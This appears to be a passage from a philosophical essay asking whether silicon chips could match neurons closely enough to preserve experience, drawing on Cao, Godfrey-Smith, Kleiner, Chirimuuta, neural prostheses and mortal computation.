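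## Whether a functionally identical substitute is possible in another material

Every argument about Joe assumes that somebody could build him, but some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that a silicon chip could send exactly the signals a neuron sends. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is a conditional, so it could be true even if these doubts are right, but it would then give no support to replacing a brain with silicon.

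Whether silicon can match a brain's function depends on how much detail the match must include. If it only has to include which neurons fire and when, many materials might match a brain. But that leaves out most of what happens in the brain, so it is a bold claim that matching systems would have the same experience. If the match must include every molecule, that claim becomes hard to deny, but perhaps only living tissue can match. For a chip to preserve someone's experience, there has to be a level of detail fine enough to make the claim believable and coarse enough for a chip to match.

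### What a neuron does

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a neuron's function includes so much of its chemistry that only something very like a neuron could perform it. According to Campero and colleagues' summary of Cao's case, a substitute would have to respond to many different chemicals, in ways that vary across its surface and with its history, and keep modifying itself. Cao counts these internal changes as part of a neuron's output because they alter how it will respond next time. Philosophers usually picture a neuron more simply, as a switch that adds up its inputs and either fires or doesn't.

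A single molecule in the brain can do several jobs. ATP supplies cells with energy, but neurons and their supporting cells also release it as a signal. ATP breaks down into adenosine, another signal, and caffeine keeps people awake largely by blocking adenosine receptors. A chip that ran on electricity would have to reproduce all this signalling even though it wouldn't need the molecules as fuel. Cao compares the problem to building a green brain. A brain's colour has no function, but probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does.

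Cao says her argument is compatible with organisational invariance. She remains a functionalist, but calls her functionalism chauvinistic because it may turn out that only brains have the functions that matter. She is more optimistic about reproducing a very specific ability under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties of the neurons would matter.

Her argument applies most strongly to the first chip in Chalmers's series. Its neighbours are alive and need real molecules, so the chip would need a supply of them and a way to replenish it. By the end of the series no living neighbours remain, and one chip could simply send another a number for how much adenosine would have been present. Building Robot, the all-silicon isomorph, might therefore be possible even if replacing neurons one at a time is not. Mogensen separates the doubt about replacing single neurons from the doubt about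 building Robot, and sets the first aside.

### How much the details matter

Spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, are probably the easiest thing to copy. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. Spike timing varied from trial to trial when the current was steady, but when it fluctuated as natural input does, the spikes came at the same times to within about a millisecond. A chip would not need to time its spikes more precisely than the neurons did.

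Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input, do a lot of processing before the cell fires. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes of a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron. This took networks five to eight layers deep, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed one type of receptor from the neuron model. The result is evidence against treating a neuron as a simple switch, but it gives no reason to rule out a silicon substitute, since the successful networks ran on ordinary computers.

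Some signals don't travel through synapses. Szabolcs Oláh and colleagues reported in 2009 that certain cells in the cortex release an inhibitory chemical that spreads through the surrounding tissue and affects the great majority of nearby neurons, whether or not a synapse joins them. Nitric oxide, a gas, also diffuses between cells. Glial cells affect behaviour too. Cao cites research in which one type, astrocytes, influenced how fruit flies startled and moved towards chemicals.

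Neurons also respond to the electric fields around them. In rat brain slices, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues (2011) found that fields like those in a living brain changed the voltage across a neuron's membrane by less than half a millivolt. A resting neuron typically needs a change of 10 millivolts or more to fire, but slow fields still strongly influenced when already active neurons fired. Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues (2019) cut a slice of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, completely in two. A slow wave of activity still crossed the gap when the pieces were close together.

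Finally, neurons grow and repair themselves. Alessio Attardo and colleagues (2015) watched the small bumps on mouse hippocampal dendrites where most excitatory signals arrive, and estimated that they last one to two weeks on average. So a chip with fixed connections might match a neuron for a few hours but not for a year.

Electronics can imitate each of these properties separately. A device can sense chemicals, produce electric fields and change its own connections. The difficulty is doing everything at once in the space of a cell, and Cao infers from the length of the list that nothing unlike a neuron could do it. She points out that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computing. But this matters only if the substitute has to simulate a neuron's proteins. Chalmers asks it to reproduce their effects on other cells, which may be much simpler.

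### Metabolism and brain waves

Cao's argument concerns what a neuron's chemistry does for other neurons. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, thinks that metabolism is more closely connected with experience. He wants to make sense of living activity as a physical process, cognition as a living activity, and experience in cognitive systems that have a metabolism. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, replies that Godfrey-Smith achieves none of these, largely because of what metabolism is like and how it divides into modules.

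*Minds, machines, and molecules* makes a different objection. It interprets Godfrey-Smith as saying that experience depends on the scale of the activities inside living things, the context in which they occur and the role of chance in them. According to the paper, some existing machines already meet these conditions and so are candidates for sentience. If that is right, the conditions exclude today's computer chips but do not require a substitute to be alive.

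In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), the text of a talk, Godfrey-Smith gives more weight to large-scale electrical activity. Neurons signal to one another across synapses, but they also take part in slower, more diffuse rhythms, which researchers can record from the scalp as brain waves. These rhythms come partly from ions crossing cell membranes in amounts too small to trigger a spike. He conjectures that experience needs both the network of synaptic signalling and the rhythms.

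Some of his evidence comes from flies. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues (2020) showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. A fly's brain activity normally followed the flicker of the large object. When the researchers switched on a reward circuit to make the small object more attractive, a faster rhythm that the brain produces by itself became synchronised with the small object's flicker. So the rhythm follows whatever the fly is attending to.

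Godfrey-Smith also thinks the rhythms would explain why sights, sounds, moods and bodily feelings come together in a single overall experience. A pattern that spans the brain can be influenced by all the senses at once. Block objected that electric lights constantly expose people to flicker, which should disturb the rhythms and have obvious effects on experience if the rhythms matter so much. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question.

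The fly experiments connect the rhythms with attention, but they can't show whether the rhythms do anything besides helping neurons fire together. If that is all they do, chips that fired at the right moments would preserve their contribution. If they also affect neurons through electric fields, the chips would have to produce the fields too. Godfrey-Smith thinks engineers may be able to build a system with suitable rhythms, and that it might not have to be alive. His objection is to ordinary computers, which only model such activity.

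Chandaria and colleagues note that if experience is the brain's electromagnetic field, as some theories hold, a conscious machine might also need hardware designed to generate richly structured fields. On these theories, a chip that only sent its neighbours the signals the field would have caused would not be enough, even if every neuron then behaved normally. This again implies that the material contributes something beyond its function.

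### Computation that depends on its hardware

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru propose biological computationalism, a middle position between functionalism and the view that only living things are conscious. In their summary, *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026), they describe three properties of computation in brains. It mixes sudden events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. Its levels don't separate, so nobody can say where the algorithm ends and the hardware begins. The need to save energy also shapes it throughout. They conclude that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate", but they explicitly allow that a new kind of machine might compute in the same way.

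The claim about levels is the strongest objection to replacement, because if every change to the hardware changes the computation, no chip could do exactly what a neuron does. But the brain constantly replaces its own molecules without losing its abilities, so some changes to the hardware must preserve the important functions. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's comparison with a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. Chirimuuta thinks living material may be crucial to the brain's functions even though those functions survive many changes to it. Cao and Chirimuuta may disagree about whether the brain has stable patterns of this kind that another material could share.

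The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced a related idea, "mortal computation", in 2022. Normally a program can move from one computer to another. Hinton imagined cheap hardware in which each copy has its own unknown quirks and learns by exploiting them. What one copy has learned is of no use to another, so it is lost when that copy fails.

Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, argues that if consciousness is a computation at all, it must be a mortal one:

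1. Suppose that being conscious consists in performing a certain computation, and that a program could specify this computation.
2. Every program is a combination of basic operations from some computer's instruction set.
3. So anything that performs the computation must be able to perform those operations.
4. But some conscious animals can't be programmed, because they can't perform the operations in any computer's instruction set.
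5. So no program could specify the computation that makes them conscious.

The third step is the weak one. A laptop program can specify the rules of the three-component system, and the three cells follow those rules even though they could never run the laptop's instruction set. If Kleiner replies that the cells are therefore not performing the same computation as the laptop, then their computation is mortal by his definition. Yet we can move it to other hardware by replacing the cells with water tanks, so being mortal in this sense does not prevent replacement. Kleiner allows that a machine running an ordinary program might realise a mortal computation, and leaves the question to future research.

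*Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (Wang, 2026) applies the idea of mortal computation to replacing neurons. Such computation continually uses up energy, depends on the peculiarities of one physical system, and decays. Wang finds the same features in consciousness. He doubts that a silicon part could match a neuron's long-term regulation and decline, though it might match the neuron's electrical responses for a while. He concludes that equivalent substitutes are possible in the widest sense but that the laws of nature rule them out.

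Computer chips also use energy and wear out, so those two properties don't set neurons apart. Kleiner observes in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth associates with life may not be unique to living things. A neuron's dependence on its particular physical system is a more serious obstacle, because it prevents engineers from copying the neuron's settings directly into a chip. They could still train the chip to respond as the neuron does. Hinton suggested a similar way to transfer what mortal hardware has learned.

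Other writers focus on energy. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, Thagard (2022) argues that trade-offs between energy and information count against the claim that minds can run on any material. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta reports that a brain runs on about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 million. She thinks brains are so efficient because they exploit the particular properties of their material, so doing the same things in another material takes a great deal of energy. Even neuromorphic chips copy only the brain's electrical impulses, not its chemical signals.

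The amount of power a silicon brain might need is a good reason not to expect one soon. It matters less to Chalmers's argument, because a silicon brain that needed its own power station would break no law of nature. Chirimuuta says that impracticality amounts to natural impossibility only when a computation would need something like a planet-sized computer, and she intends her argument to be about what is feasible.

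### Devices that already exist

Surgeons already replace parts of the nervous system with electronics, and the most successful replacements are in the sense organs. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses and deliver them to the auditory nerve. An implant uses 12 to 22 electrodes in place of about 3,500 inner hair cells. Many users can follow a conversation, although music often sounds poor to them.

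In 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues published a trial of PRIMA, a chip 2 millimetres wide that sits under the retina and replaces light-sensing cells lost to disease. Special glasses project a camera's image in infrared light onto the chip's 378 pixels. The pixels convert the light into current, which stimulates the retina's surviving cells.

Devices inside the brain mostly add signals to living tissue instead of replacing it. Eduardo Fernández and colleagues (2021) placed an array of 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years. When they stimulated her cortex through the electrodes, she saw spots of light and could identify some letters and the edges of objects. The implant bypassed her eyes and optic nerves, but her visual cortex was still producing what she saw.

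Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) came closer to the design of Chalmers's chips. They recorded from two neighbouring areas of the hippocampus in people with epilepsy and built a mathematical model that predicted the second area's firing from the first's. They then stimulated the second area with the patterns the model predicted for successful memories.

| Device | What it stands in for | Result |
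|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | Hair cells of the inner ear | Many users understand speech |
| PRIMA | Light-sensing cells of the retina | 26 of 32 people could read at least two more lines of an eye chart after a year |
| Visual cortex array | Eyes and optic nerves | Spots of light, some letters and edges |
| Hippocampal prosthesis | Nothing, since it assists living tissue | Short-term memory 37 per cent better |

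Engineers have also built single artificial neurons. In 2000 Attila Szücs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to living neurons from the circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. The circuit's rhythm had broken down, and the electronic neuron restored it. Kamal Abu-Hassan and colleagues (2019) built silicon circuits with an electronic counterpart for each type of ion channel in two kinds of rat neuron. When they fed in 60 patterns of current, the circuits reproduced the neurons' voltages with 94 to 97 per cent accuracy. Shuai Fu and colleagues (2025) made an artificial neuron that matches a living one in the voltage, energy and frequency of its spikes. They built it with protein wires from bacteria, which slightly supports Cao's view because a biological material helped them match a biological function.

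None of these devices tests the thought experiment. Hardly anyone thinks that the hair cells or the retina make up experience, so replacing them, like replacing the optic nerve, only replaces part of the input pathway. The brain implants leave in place the tissue that may make up experience. The artificial neurons copy electrical behaviour, but nobody has used them to replace the neurons behind a person's experience. Even with a perfect implant in the visual cortex, the patient would report no change whether or not their experience had changed, which is also the problem with Schneider's chip test. But the devices show that living neurons can work with signals from electronics, and that a coarse substitute can restore useful hearing and sight.

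### What has to match

Chalmers argues that practical obstacles to building his chips don't count against his principle. A lack of room in the skull for a silicon neuron, for example, has no bearing on what experience depends on. Gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems, he argues, and it would be arbitrary to accept the principle only for those. If no silicon device could ever do a neuron's job, silicon systems are irrelevant to the principle. This is correct as a defence of the principle. But the principle was interesting largely because it seemed to show that silicon systems could be conscious, and that conclusion depends on whether silicon can do the job.

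To the complaint about chemistry, a functionalist can reply that a chemical either affects the organisation, in which case the substitute has to copy the effect, or doesn't, in which case we can ignore it. Suppose that B in the three-component system also releases a gas when it fires, which stops A from firing at the next step. The true rule for A is then

A(t+1) = input(t) AND NOT B(t).

If the system starts at 0 0 0 and receives a pulse at every step, it settles into a cycle of five states: 1 0 0, 1 0 1, 1 1 1, 0 1 1 and 0 0 1. Its output is off for one step in five. If we replace B with a water tank that sends C the right pulses but releases no gas, A fires at every step and the output stays on permanently. A tank that also releases the gas, or blocks A in some other way, restores the cycle, so the gas matters only because of its effect on A.

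*Is the mind a program?*, a forum post from 2024, states that a simulation can work at a given level of description only if the brain's state at that level is enough to predict its later states, without lower-level details. If spikes alone don't predict later spikes, the simulation must also include whatever else is needed to predict them.

In *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Parra (2025) argues that anyone who wants to ignore the electric fields, chemistry and quantum effects in neurons should have to show that they don't matter. He also thinks that copying them all is hopeless, because the fields act so fast that, past a certain level of detail, even a simple system would take longer than the age of the universe to simulate. Mitchell Porter replies in a comment on the post that complicated neurons don't refute the computational theory of mind and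 only require a finer-grained simulation. Porter is right that complexity alone doesn't refute the theory. Parra's objection about speed applies only if the substitute has to simulate the physics of the fields, and a different physical device might produce their effects directly.

But many details matter only slightly, and the functionalist's reply doesn't cover these. Godfrey-Smith argues that because of them, the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes no sense. A process might take a millisecond longer in a chip, or two processes might be slightly less well synchronised. These are tiny functional differences, so functional sameness is always a matter of degree. As surgeons replaced more neurons with chips, he says, the differences would build up, and experience might change "First a little, then a lot."

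Chalmers partly anticipated this in his 1996 book, writing that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Neurons are noisy, so the same input can produce a range of outputs. A chip whose output falls within that range does only what the neuron itself might have done. Michael London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 extra spikes in the cells it signals to. Even without chips, two identical brains would therefore soon differ in which neurons fired and when, so it would be unreasonable to require a chip to match a neuron's output exactly.

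Godfrey-Smith replies that comparing single responses is the wrong test, because neurons change as they work. The range itself therefore keeps moving, and small discrepancies compound over time. How serious this is depends on the kind of error. Suppose a neuron adds up equal signals from 10,000 chips, each of which is out by 1 per cent. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically out by 0.01 per cent. If all the chips err in the same direction, the total is out by the full 1 per cent, and later changes in the neuron may make this worse. Engineers would have to correct shared errors and copy the way neurons change, which is demanding but requires much less than exact sameness.

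Chalmers's principle covers only systems with exactly the same fine-grained functional organisation. To apply it to chips that only approximate neurons, he has to add that a small difference in organisation makes at most a small difference in experience. Anyone who rejects this addition has to explain why drinking a cup of coffee or losing a few neurons, which also changes the brain's fine-grained organisation, doesn't end a person's experience.

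Chalmers's argument about Joe still mostly works if the chips only approximate the neurons they replace. Joe is then no longer an exact isomorph of the original person, and he might speak a moment later or choose a slightly different word. But if he still reasons well and judges that the uniforms are bright red, he is as badly mistaken about his faded experience as he was before. Anyone who found the original Joe impossible should find this one nearly as hard to believe, and critics who thought he was possible can give the same answers. The argument fails only if the errors grow until Joe becomes confused or starts to say that the colours are fading, because his experience could then fade along with his functioning, as it does when people fall asleep.

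So the chips have to keep Joe's reasoning and his judgements about his experience roughly as they were, and nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry they must reproduce to do that. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled a fruit fly's brain with about 125,000 very simple artificial neurons, using little more than the neurons' connections and the transmitter each one releases. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This supports Cao's optimism about narrow abilities, but it doesn't show that such a simple model could reproduce a person's judgements about the colour of a uniform.

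Chalmers's argument also requires the chips to work only for the length of a basketball game. Cao suggests that we might ignore learning if we cared only about a few hundred milliseconds, though she adds that neurons adjust themselves even over shorter periods. Most growth and repair is much slower. Chips that copied everything except growth and repair would be no use to a patient who needed them for years, but they might last through a game.
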